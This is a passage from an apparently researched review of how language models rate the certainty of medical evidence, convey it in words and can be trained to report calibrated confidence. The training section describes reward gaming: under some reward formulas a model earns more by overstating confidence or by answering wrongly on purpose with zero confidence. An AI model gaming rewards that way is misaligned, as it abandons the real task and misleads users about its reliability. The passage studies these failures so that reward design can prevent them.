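
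The reversals have the opposite problem, because their text reveals too much. One describes a trial of lockable boxes for storing pesticides in 53,382 households in rural Sri Lanka. It reports that the boxes did not reduce self-poisoning (293 cases per 100,000 people with boxes, 318 without; P = 0.33) and ends by calling this a reversal. The label, "high", refers to the evidence that supposedly supported the boxes before the trial. A model might answer "high" because the trial was so large, and be marked correct even though it graded the evidence against the boxes.

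These texts are also easy to recognise. Their median length is 130 words, compared with 22 for the Trialstreamer claims, and they make up 77 percent of the claims with a high grade. The overall AUROC of 71.8 is the average of four figures, one for each grade against the rest. If the probe separated the high-grade claims perfectly, the other three would average

(4 × 71.8 − 100) / 3 = 62.4

This is close to the 59.9 that Tayebi Arasteh found when training and testing within a single source, so the ability to distinguish grades among similar texts was probably weaker than the headline figure suggests.

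The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) labels have another fault, which is that the Task Force's letter grades combine certainty with net benefit (a service's benefit minus its harms). In USPSTF's *Grade Definitions*, C means at least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small, and D means moderate or high certainty that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. Only an I grade means that the evidence is insufficient. The USPSTF procedure manual describes a separate three-level rating for certainty, which would have been a better basis for the labels.

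Screening for genital herpes has a D grade, so Tayebi Arasteh labelled its certainty very low, although the Task Force is at least moderately certain of its conclusion. The label treats the claim "this screening helps people", which is probably false, as a claim with weak evidence, even though the study's aim was to keep truth and evidence separate. The problem affects 26 of the 122 USPSTF claims, 19 with a D and seven with a C. They are too few to change the overall accuracy, but they matter for the test of transfer between grading systems because a probe that measured certainty perfectly would have failed on them.

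The near-chance accuracy of the stated grades is thus weak evidence about whether a model can apply GRADE. An adequate test would give the model everything a GRADE reviewer needs and compare its grade with those of several trained reviewers. Ratings made from full trial reports, covered earlier, agreed with human ratings better than chance, though not well. The prompt also asked for only a grade, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that other prompts or further training might narrow the gap.

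The practical warning still holds. Someone who pastes a single sentence into a chatbot and asks how strong the evidence is will get a confident-looking grade, but the grades from the open-weight models in this experiment were unrelated even to a rough measure of the trial's quality.

### Confidence when the evidence is in the prompt

Models do better when the prompt contains the evidence and researchers vary its strength. Nazzal did this with the fictional memory cases, scoring how far each leaned towards Alzheimer-type disease or depression. The confidence of gpt-4.1-nano rose by about 1.1 percentage points for each point the evidence moved away from an even balance. It fell by 4.8 percentage points when the case lacked useful information, such as cognitive tests or a relative's account. Among cases with a right answer, confidence was about 5 percentage points higher when the model was correct,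 after allowing for the strength of the evidence.

Conflicting evidence barely changed the model's confidence (a drop of 0.1 points, P = 0.94). This is a serious gap because GRADE reviewers treat unexplained conflict between studies as a reason for less certainty, although conflicting symptoms in one patient differ from conflicting trials. Formatting also affected confidence. Giving the two diagnoses by name instead of by letter lowered it by 3.2 points, two-thirds as much as leaving out useful information did.

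Nazzal ran the same cases on newer models. GPT-5.5 correctly diagnosed every case that had a right answer, with an average confidence of 78.6 percent. It was underconfident, but its confidence still varied with the evidence. Of the other models, GPT-5 was the best at giving higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones (AUROC 0.92), and the smaller GPT-5 nano was the worst (0.64). These figures are based on few errors, only about six for GPT-5.

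Tahermazandarani and colleagues were more pessimistic. Besides removing the correct option from examination questions, they added warnings to intact questions. The strongest warning was that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-5's average confidence fell only from 80.9 to 79.8 percent, and no model's fell by more than about four points. The researchers regard this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but a well-calibrated model should have ignored the warnings, because they removed no information and accuracy hardly changed.

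When the correct option was removed, Llama 3 8B gave a wrong answer with high confidence (above 80 percent) to 83 percent of the questions. GPT-4o did so for 43 percent and GPT-5 for 19 percent.

The researchers also compared the confidence that models stated with the probability they assigned to the letter of the chosen answer, another signal hidden from readers. Llama 3 8B stated 97 percent confidence on average, but the probability of its chosen letter averaged only 28 percent. The most probable of four options must have at least 25 percent, so this figure suggests that the model gave all four nearly equal probability. It could also mean that the software measured the probability at the wrong point in the answer. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 86 percent and its letter probability 88 percent, both far too high. An internal signal is therefore not always more reliable than stated confidence.

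Information about a real patient usually arrives gradually. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 facts each and revealed them one at a time. After each fact, a model had to choose one of ten diagnoses or wait. Three leading commercial models marked the point where the facts first ruled out every diagnosis but the right one, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. They then tested nine open-weight models.

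Qwen3-8B answered before the evidence was sufficient in 99 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 25 percent. The models could often identify the right diagnosis once they had enough evidence. In cases they had not yet answered by then, they gave it an average probability of between 70 and 86 percent. Making the models wait raised accuracy by 30 to 48 percentage points in the cases they had answered early.

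Letting the models reason before answering made them more likely to answer early. In seven models, reasoning raised the share of early answers to between 94 and 99.7 percent. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that share rose from 25 to 97 percent, and accuracy fell from 70.5 to 28.5 percent. The models may have treated each prompt like an exam question, to be solved with the facts given. Reasoning does not reliably reduce overconfidence, though it helps with many other tasks.

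Feng and colleagues also reordered the facts that came before the point of sufficiency, which changed the final outcome in 29 to 53 percent of cases. Some of these changes are expected, since a model that answers early will have seen different facts. But outcomes also differed when the model had waited long enough to see the same facts in both orders and had given the ten diagnoses similar probabilities. GRADE avoids this problem because reviewers assess all the studies together, but software that reads trial reports one by one could be vulnerable to it.

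Developers could ask a model directly whether it has enough information to answer. The prompt in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) tells a model not to answer the question but to estimate the probability that it could answer correctly "without seeking any additional information". The researchers can then compare this estimate with whether the model's answer is correct. This gives a model a way to report that it lacks information, which Tayebi Arasteh's four grades did not. The estimate still measures the model's confidence, not the certainty of the evidence.

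## Putting certainty into words

Readers can misunderstand the words used to convey even an accurate grade. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives reviewers standard sentences that combine the size of an effect with the certainty of the evidence. High certainty needs no qualifier ("reduces"). Moderate certainty takes "probably" or "likely", and low certainty takes "may" or "the evidence suggests". For very low certainty, reviewers write that the evidence is very uncertain. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* (2026) still uses a short version of this list.

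One of their examples is a review of whether waiving fees leads more people to have cataract surgery. The risk ratio was 1.94, with an interval from 1.14 to 3.31, and the certainty was low because of indirectness and imprecision. If the increase counts as moderate, the correct sentence is the low-certainty one in the first column of sentences below. The other entries show how the wording changes with a different grade or a smaller effect.

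| Certainty | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Waiving fees increases the uptake of surgery | Waiving fees increases uptake slightly | Waiving fees results in little to no difference in uptake |
| Moderate | Waiving fees probably increases uptake | Waiving fees probably increases uptake slightly | Waiving fees probably results in little to no difference in uptake |
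| Low | Waiving fees may increase uptake | Waiving fees may increase uptake slightly | Waiving fees may result in little to no difference in uptake |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of waiving fees on uptake | The same | The same |

For evidence of very low certainty, the lowest grade, reviewers may also write "may increase uptake but the evidence is very uncertain". This wording keeps the direction of the effect, but a reader who stops at "may increase uptake" will think the evidence is of low certainty.

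Reviewers choose the word for an effect's size from the best estimate of the absolute effect, not the relative effect. The width of the interval affects only the certainty. For example, a treatment might raise quality of life by an estimated 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, where 1 point is enough to matter. If certainty is low, reviewers write "the treatment may increase quality of life". Many investigators would instead report no significant difference, which readers of the Naranex abstract seem to have taken as proof that the drugs were equally good.

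A sentence built this way can claim more than the rating supports. In the pneumonia review, for example, reviewers who asked only whether steroids reduce deaths at all could rate the evidence high. Someone who considers the estimate of 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 a large effect might then write that steroids result in a large reduction in deaths, even though the high rating applied only to whether they reduce deaths at all. Software that writes these sentences therefore needs the reviewers' threshold as well as their grade and estimate.

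Santesso and colleagues developed the phrases in workshops and a survey, in which 72 percent of respondents were specialists in review or guideline methods. For low certainty, half the respondents rejected "appears", and some thought it sounded supernatural. The team dropped "appears" but kept "suggests", although 57 percent had rejected it. Respondents also found "may" vague, since it could mean "may or may not". The survey measured which sentences specialists would accept, so it doesn't show how patients or doctors understand them.

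### What readers understand

In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) tested GRADE wording on the public. They gave 995 adults in the United States and Norway a summary of a trial that tested whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Each summary described the certainty of the evidence in GRADE's terms, in everyday language (such as "not very confident") or not at all. Half the summaries also included a margin of error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers among people who did not see the margin of error.

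| Question | No certainty wording | GRADE wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sure can we be of the effect? (US) | 20.9 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| The same (Norway) | 42.5 | 42.3 | 52.6 |
| Is too little known to be sure? (US) | 67.4 | 79.7 | 88.9 |
| The same (Norway) | 81.2 | 78.9 | 81.6 |

The researchers conclude that plain language helped and GRADE language did not. The claim about plain language is reasonable, though about half or more of the readers given plain wording still misjudged how sure they could be. The claim about GRADE language is weaker, because it relies on plain wording differing from the control group by a statistically significant amount when GRADE wording did not. On the first question, plain and GRADE wording differed by 4.5 points in the US and 10.3 in Norway, and chance could explain either difference.

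Adding a margin of error to the plain wording did not solve the problem. Only about 27 percent of the people who saw the margin of error could pick the statement that matched it. Adding it also lowered the share of correct answers to the first question, from 37.4 to 27.8 percent in the US and from 52.6 to 36.7 percent in Norway, because more people decided that the evidence was "very unsure". They may have counted the same doubt twice, once from the wording and once from the margin of error.

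In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) tested subtler differences in wording. They randomly assigned 1,727 German adults to read one of eight summaries about Oroxil, an invented drug for tinnitus. Some read that studies "show" that Oroxil "can" reduce tinnitus, and others read that studies "indicate" that it "may". The wording did not clearly change how effective people thought the drug was (P = 0.25).

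Giving explicit reasons for doubt had little more effect. When the summary mentioned that the studies were small and the company had left some unpublished, 56 percent of readers thought the drug might help. That fell to 47 percent when the summary added that the participants had all been exposed to noise at work. But the version with three reasons did not differ significantly from the version with only one, so the drop may be due to chance.

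A reader could also mistake a word about certainty for one about the size of the effect, and read "may reduce" as "reduces a little". Holst and colleagues found little sign of this, as neither GRADE nor plain wording changed how much benefit people thought the glasses had. Büchter and colleagues' results can't show whether readers make this mistake, because the answer options mixed certainty with effect, running from "it is proven that Oroxil can help" to "definitely does not help". The confusion does worry people who work with guidelines. In *Co-design workshops to develop evidence synthesis summary formats*, one participant warned that readers can misinterpret very low certainty as meaning that a treatment doesn't work.

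### What models do to qualifiers

Language models can drop qualifiers altogether when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people without a number or limit, used the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, investigators in one trial reported that two doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

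Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries did.

| Model | Simple request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
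| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have led the models to produce them, just as telling someone not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. Summary length is another possible explanation. A single generalised conclusion was enough for a summary to count as generalised, so a model that wrote more when asked for accuracy had more chances to include one. The statistical analysis did not adjust for length.

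They recommend Claude for summaries because its results did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the number of generalised conclusions from 20 to 40 (P = 0.064). They counted ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralise because its result, 41, just reached significance (P = 0.047).

For full articles, the researchers also had expert-written summaries from the medical digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds ratios exaggerate differences in rates when an event is common. For LLaMA 3.3 70B, the odds ratio against the original abstracts was 39, but the rate of generalised conclusions was only about four and a half times as high, at 89 percent compared with 20 percent in the abstracts.

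The study measures how broad a claim is, which is related to certainty but not the same. By that measure, GRADE's own phrases would count as too broad. "Vitamin D probably reduces falls" is in the present tense and doesn't limit whom it covers. Peters and Chin-Yee also note that many of the generalised summaries kept hedges such as "may". But reviewers write "reduces" only after rating all the evidence, and a model that changes "reduced" in one trial's abstract to "reduces" has skipped that step. Readers may not notice the change, and they may not interpret the sentence as the writer intended. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) report in *Generics in science communication* that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently.

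Systematic reviews help a model more than trial abstracts do, because they often already include the qualifier. Cochrane bases its guidance for plain-language summaries partly on the GRADE phrases. Models can still lose the qualifier. Jung and colleagues' agents sometimes overstated findings that reviewers had called very uncertain, and Yun and colleagues found that models carried spin from abstracts into plain-language summaries. A simple test would be to give a model the same Cochrane conclusion worded at each of the four levels of certainty and count how often it kept the right qualifier.

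### The confidence that readers infer

If a model adds no qualifier, readers judge its reliability from the rest of the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers do this. They showed 301 Americans questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that each model internally assigned to its answer.

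The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers of the ordinary explanations did worse, at 0.59 to 0.60. These readers were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, which may be partly due to the study's design. The researchers chose questions to cover all levels of model confidence, and the models got only about half of them right, fewer than a reader used to a more accurate chatbot would expect.

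The researchers then varied the responses, which first described the model as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" and then gave a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, but long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54, against 0.57 with no explanation).

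Finally, the researchers simulated a system that matched its wording to the model's internal probability, by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to agree. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, probably because most lacked the knowledge to correct the model. They could tell when to be suspicious but not what to believe instead. (A later section covers training that rewards models for calibrated wording.)

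"Not sure" had a large effect here, while "may" had almost no effect for Oroxil. One reason could be that "I am not sure" is more direct. Another could be that Steyvers and colleagues' participants saw 40 answers with a mixture of wordings, so they could learn what "somewhat sure" meant by comparing it with "sure". Büchter and colleagues' readers saw a single summary and had nothing to compare "may" with, like someone who asks a chatbot one medical question.

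These experiments concern model confidence on questions with known answers, but length could also mislead people who use medical software. A long, fluent account of how a treatment works could make a reader trust a claim that rests on very low certainty evidence.

### Hedges and labels

The obvious objection to this wording is that it makes answers useless. Most of the reviews that Yarar and colleagues rated had very low certainty, and if every sentence in an answer contains "may", the word no longer helps a doctor choose between treatments. Holst and colleagues' participants found the summaries with plain certainty wording somewhat less helpful, and those who saw this wording without the margin of error found it harder to decide whether to wear glasses. Santesso and colleagues themselves warn that applying the phrases automatically can produce a monotonous list.

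But leaving certainty out is also misleading. Holst and colleagues cite two trials in which people tended to assume that evidence was good unless told otherwise. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting systematic reviews, recommends that reviewers give the certainty wherever they report a result, either in the sentence or in brackets after the numbers. In their still untested rubric for models' clinical answers, Jiang and colleagues similarly advise raters not to penalise extra explanation that clarifies uncertainty.

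A fixed label addresses much of the objection. "Low certainty: small trials" takes four words, and a doctor can skip it or compare it with the label on the next treatment. Hedges scattered through a paragraph are harder to compare, especially if the model varies them for style. The label should include the main reason for the rating and appear beside the full scale, since readers seem to understand these terms better when they can compare them. It also needs a sentence in plain language, because GRADE's terms alone may not help the public much. None of the experiments above tested this combination, so the evidence for it is indirect.

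A certainty label is only as reliable as the rating behind it. The GRADEpro program already generates a sentence, which reviewers can edit, from the size of the effect and the certainty rating given by a review team that has examined the trials. A chatbot could copy such a rating from a review, calculate one with fixed rules or make one up, and "moderate certainty" would look the same in all three cases. A clinical product should therefore show who made the rating, when, and for which outcome and comparison. If nobody has rated the evidence, it is better to label it "not rated" than to guess.

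## Training models to report certainty

If prompting does not produce reliable ratings, developers can train a model to give better ones. They first have to decide whether the model should report the grade that an expert panel would give a body of evidence or the probability that its own answer is right.

### Two targets and the data they need

To train a model on panels' grades, developers need bodies of evidence that reviewers have already rated. Each example should contain everything a GRADE reviewer needs, including the threshold. Such examples take a lot of time to produce. Šuster and colleagues cite an estimate that professional reviewers take about 30 minutes to rate one outcome. At that rate, their collection of 13,440 Cochrane ratings, of which only 1,909 are high, represents about 6,700 hours of work.

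Developers can train a model to report its confidence using only questions whose answers software can check, such as trivia and mathematics problems. The questions don't have to come with any evidence.

A model can be well calibrated but bad at reporting evidence grades, or the reverse. For example, reviewers gave low certainty to the evidence that waiving fees increases the uptake of cataract surgery. If asked whether waiving fees does this, a well-calibrated model might answer "yes" with 90 percent confidence, while a model trained on grades should report "low", and both would be correct.

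The model's confidence and the evidence grade overlap as training targets when the model forecasts the grade. For example, it might give a 10 percent chance that a panel would choose very low, 50 percent low, 30 percent moderate and 10 percent high. The percentages express the model's confidence about the panel's decision, while the grades describe the evidence.

### Scoring a forecast of grades

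If a model forecasts "low", it makes a smaller mistake when the panel chose moderate than when the panel chose high. The ranked probability score takes this into account:

RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + (F₃ − O₃)²

F₁ is the forecast probability that the grade is very low, F₂ that it is low or worse, and F₃ that it is moderate or worse. For the forecast above, these are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Each O is 1 if the panel's grade falls within the corresponding range and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 3.

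| Panel's grade | O₁, O₂, O₃ | Squared differences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1, 1, 1 | 0.81 + 0.16 + 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Low | 0, 1, 1 | 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Moderate | 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.01 | 0.38 |
| High | 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.81 | 1.18 |

The Brier score, a common alternative, adds up the squared error for each of the four grades and ignores their order. It would give this forecast 1.16 whether the panel chose very low or high, even though the forecast leaned towards the lower grades.

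A model cannot improve its average ranked score by exaggerating its certainty. Each term in the score is the squared error of a yes-or-no forecast, such as whether the grade is low or worse. If the true chance is 60 percent, a forecast of f has an average squared error of 0.6(1 − f)² + 0.4f², which is smallest when f is 0.6. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

Plain accuracy doesn't reward a model for reporting its uncertainty, but the ranked score does. In Šuster and colleagues' collection, 20.4 percent of the grades are very low, 33.9 percent low, 31.5 percent moderate and 14.2 percent high. Suppose that a model has learned only these shares and gets one point for each correct grade. It does best by always answering "low", which scores 0.34 points on average. Varying its answers in proportion to the shares would score only 0.28. Under the ranked score, always forecasting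 "low" with certainty brings an average penalty of 0.80, while forecasting the four shares reduces the penalty to 0.53.

In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) used the ranked score on a similar scale from climate science. They asked 19 open-weight models how much confidence experts had placed in 770 claims from US national climate assessments. To get a full forecast, they measured the probability each model gave to each of the four answer letters and rescaled these to add up to 1. Mistral-7B chose the right label for 52.9 percent of the claims. Always answering "high" would have done slightly better, because the experts had given that label to 53.9 percent of them. The researchers used the score only to evaluate models, but developers could also use it as a training reward.

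### Fine-tuning on published ratings

In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue a model's training on examples of the output they want. For GRADE, they would collect rated bodies of evidence and delete every sentence that gives the rating away. They would then set some reviews aside for testing, keeping all the ratings from one review on the same side of the split, as Šuster and colleagues did, because these ratings share much of their text. Finally, they would show the model each remaining body of evidence and adjust its weights to reduce

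loss = −log p(panel's grade)

This loss is also proper, so the model can learn a sensible spread of probabilities over the four grades. Users who see only the most probable grade don't see that spread, so developers have to extract it, for example with Koneru and colleagues' method.

EvidenceGRADEr, a classifier built by Šuster and colleagues, seems to have needed more training examples. They had discarded ratings that didn't add up, and when they added the deductions from those ratings to the training data, F1 rose from 0.02 to 0.39 for publication bias and from 0.11 to 0.41 for indirectness. The number of positive examples of publication bias had grown only from 519 to 881. Trying two other text models made little difference.

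No later team appears to have fine-tuned a large language model on panels' grades. The nearest recent work, Deka and Singh's *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), trained models to judge claims. It used about 14,000 biomedical and health claims, each with a passage of evidence and a verdict (supported, contradicted or unaddressed). The best fine-tuned model, Gemma 4 31B, had an average F1 of 0.483 over the three verdicts, compared with 0.450 for the best model without fine-tuning.

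BioBERT, a much smaller language model for biomedical text, scored 0.560 when trained to give verdicts alone. It saw only the claim, so it must have relied on medical knowledge or on patterns in the wording. The fine-tuned models received the evidence in the prompt during training and learned to write an evidence passage, but during testing they received only the claim and still had to write one. A model trained this way may learn to produce evidence whether or not it has any, which would be a flaw in software that rates certainty.

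### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, to report its confidence. The model answered a trivia question. The researchers then kept that answer unchanged and had the model state its confidence from 0 to 10, which they converted to a probability q. Apart from some rescaling, the reward was log q if the answer was right and log(1 − q) if it was wrong.

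The trained model was tested on medical examination, trivia and common-sense questions. The table compares it with the untrained model.

| Test questions | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical examinations | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Common sense | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Trivia | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

The medical result is encouraging because the model had trained only on trivia. Its accuracy on the medical questions hardly changed (50.7 percent before training and 51.6 percent after). But an AUROC of 0.66 is too low for a doctor to rely on the model's stated confidence to catch errors.

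Developers can lower a model's calibration error without retraining it. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on questions about medical images. All were overconfident, and larger models were not reliably better. The researchers then fitted a curve that converted stated confidence into a more realistic probability. For the mid-sized models, this cut the calibration error on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042. AUROC stayed the same, because the conversion lowers every score without changing their order. To improve the ranking, the researchers had to add other information, such as signs that an answer did not depend on the image. The rise in AUROC on the medical examinations is therefore better evidence that Bani-Harouni and colleagues' training worked than the fall in calibration error.

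Rewarding confidence in right answers and penalising it in wrong ones, as *CARE* (2026) does for questions about medical images, is not enough to make a model report its certainty accurately, because the result also depends on the reward formula. Suppose a model that states confidence q receives a reward of q for a right answer and −q for a wrong one. If its probability of being right is p, its average reward is q(2p − 1). A model with a 60 percent chance of being right would then get the highest average reward by stating 100 percent confidence.

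Bani-Harouni and colleagues left the model's answers alone. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained answers and confidence together with the reward

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². It is highest when q equals p, where it comes to p². The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true probability.

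The first term of the reward is needed to keep the model from giving wrong answers on purpose. A model that has a 30 percent chance of being right, and reports that chance as its confidence, gets an average reward of 0.09. Without the first term, its average would be −0.21, and it would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, for a reward of 0.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on HotpotQA, a set of non-medical, general-knowledge questions that come with paragraphs to read. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained only to answer correctly had a calibration error of 0.37 on these questions, while the version trained with their reward had an error of 0.03. Accuracy was almost the same (63.0 and 62.1 percent). On six other sets of questions, also non-medical, the errors were 0.46 and 0.21, which means that much of the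 miscalibration remained on unfamiliar material. Asking the first version to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its error on HotpotQA only to 0.34.

Small changes to the reward can bring back the incentive to cheat. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards on similar questions. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

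| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and squared error | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and twice the squared error | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Squared error only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the penalty doubled, the model earns more reward on average by answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right is below 50 percent, so it mostly gave up on the harder questions. It sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did almost no damage on one set of mathematics problems, so developers could miss the fault if they tested only on those problems. They could also miss it if they looked only at calibration, because a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated.

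Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough information should answer "unknown" with full confidence or guess with almost no confidence. The first option seems better for rating the certainty of medical evidence, since reviewers report "the evidence is very uncertain" as a finding.

A model trained to forecast a panel's grade has no incentive to answer badly, because the panel has already decided the grade and a bad answer cannot make the forecast come true. The ranked probability score can therefore serve as the whole reward. Tan and colleagues' proofs cover only answers that are simply right or wrong, and Tan and colleagues leave forecasts over several categories to future work.

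In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three possible diagnoses for a patient, each with its own confidence. In one example, the model gave tuberculosis 40 percent, pneumonia 30 percent and bronchitis 30 percent. The lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 when a model trained to give one diagnosis answered three times. However, the first diagnosis on the list was correct 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the single-answer model. Their reward treats the answers as unordered, which makes sense for diseases but not for grades of certainty, because grades are ranked.

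None of the models in these reinforcement learning experiments had more than 9 billion parameters. The large commercial models of late 2026 may respond differently to the same rewards.

### Training on what readers conclude

A model can state an accurate probability in words that readers misunderstand. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* by scoring the conclusions readers drew instead of the probability the model stated. They first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs about the same topic. Another model summarised these, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and they trained Llama to imitate the summaries.

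They then trained Llama with reinforcement learning. Llama wrote a paragraph, and a program simulating a reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. A confidently wrong paragraph led the simulated reader to give the right answer a low probability, which lowered the reward.

On expert-written biomedical questions, simulated readers' forecasts were better calibrated than with a model trained only for factual accuracy, and similarly or more accurate. Human readers confirmed the improvement on trivia, but the researchers did not test them on the biomedical questions. The researchers also told readers to ignore their prior knowledge, which doctors would use.

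The method could suit certainty ratings well, because the word "may" had little effect on the German readers of the Oroxil summaries. Developers could have readers guess the panel's grade from a model's answer and score the guesses with the ranked probability score. The model would then learn whichever wording leads to good guesses. But Band and colleagues define calibration relative to a particular reader, and wording that works for a simulated reader or a methods specialist may not work for a patient.

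### Looking up a rating

Panels have already rated the evidence for many questions, and software can find those ratings instead of producing new ones. It would break the user's question into population, treatment, comparison and outcome, search a database of published ratings for a match, and copy the grade with its reasons and date. If it found no close match, it would report that no rating was available.

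Copying the grade is the easy part. Šuster and colleagues used software to extract grades from Cochrane tables, and 93 percent matched the grades people had extracted by hand. The errors were blanks, which are much safer than wrong grades.

Finding the right document is harder. Deka and Singh searched PubMed, the main index of medical articles, for evidence on each claim. When they knew the article behind a claim, it appeared in the top ten results only 22 percent of the time. They then had language models judge the claims. The average F1 was 0.331 from the claim alone, 0.343 with the retrieved abstracts and 0.648 with the reference evidence. The models could apparently use good evidence, although some reference passages may have revealed the verdict.

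Searching for ratings should be easier than this. Cochrane's database held 8,034 reviews in June 2020, far fewer than the number of papers in PubMed, and its summary tables already list the population, treatment, comparison and outcome. The main danger is finding a rating that almost fits the question, such as one for deaths when the user asked about hospital stays, or one for adults when the patient is a child. Researchers could measure how often this happens by having reviewers check a sample of matches, which would cost far less than training a model to grade evidence.

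### Four failures and their remedies

Grades are noisy labels because trained reviewers often disagree. Training with a proper scoring rule can account for some of this noise. Suppose that, given similar evidence, two panels in three choose low and the third chooses moderate. A forecast of low with certainty has an average ranked score of 0.33, while a forecast of two-thirds low and one-third moderate scores 0.22. Lower is better, so training favours the split forecast. With only a few thousand examples, however, a model may memorise individual grades instead of learning how often panels disagree. Developers could reduce this risk by collecting several independent grades for the same evidence. Stating the reviewers' threshold in the prompt would remove another source of apparent noise. Both remedies are supported more by reasoning than by experiments, and neither would correct a mistake that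 all the raters share.

A model may also learn to grade certainty from a claim's wording. In Tayebi Arasteh's study, a classifier given only the wording predicted the labels better than probes did, and fine-tuning on the same claims would probably teach a model the same shortcut. The best remedy is to change the evidence while keeping the wording fixed. Damani and colleagues did something similar when they removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each HotpotQA question, so the question's wording did not reveal how much evidence the model had. In a medical version, researchers would remove trials from a rated body of evidence, or add missing data, and ask reviewers to grade it again.

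There is modest evidence that information about the trials themselves helps. When Šuster and colleagues gave their classifier details of each trial, including its risk-of-bias judgements, F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.74 for risk of bias and from 0.47 to 0.51 for inconsistency. They could match trials to ratings for only 27 percent of their examples.

Ratings also go out of date. Šuster and colleagues' labels come from a 26 June 2020 copy of Cochrane's database, so a model trained on them could not have learned that a 2023 update withdrew the claim that vitamin D helps with asthma. Training on confidence has the same weakness. Training against a 2017 answer key would have rewarded a model for assigning high confidence to the claim that vitamin D prevents severe asthma attacks, and the model would have seemed well calibrated.

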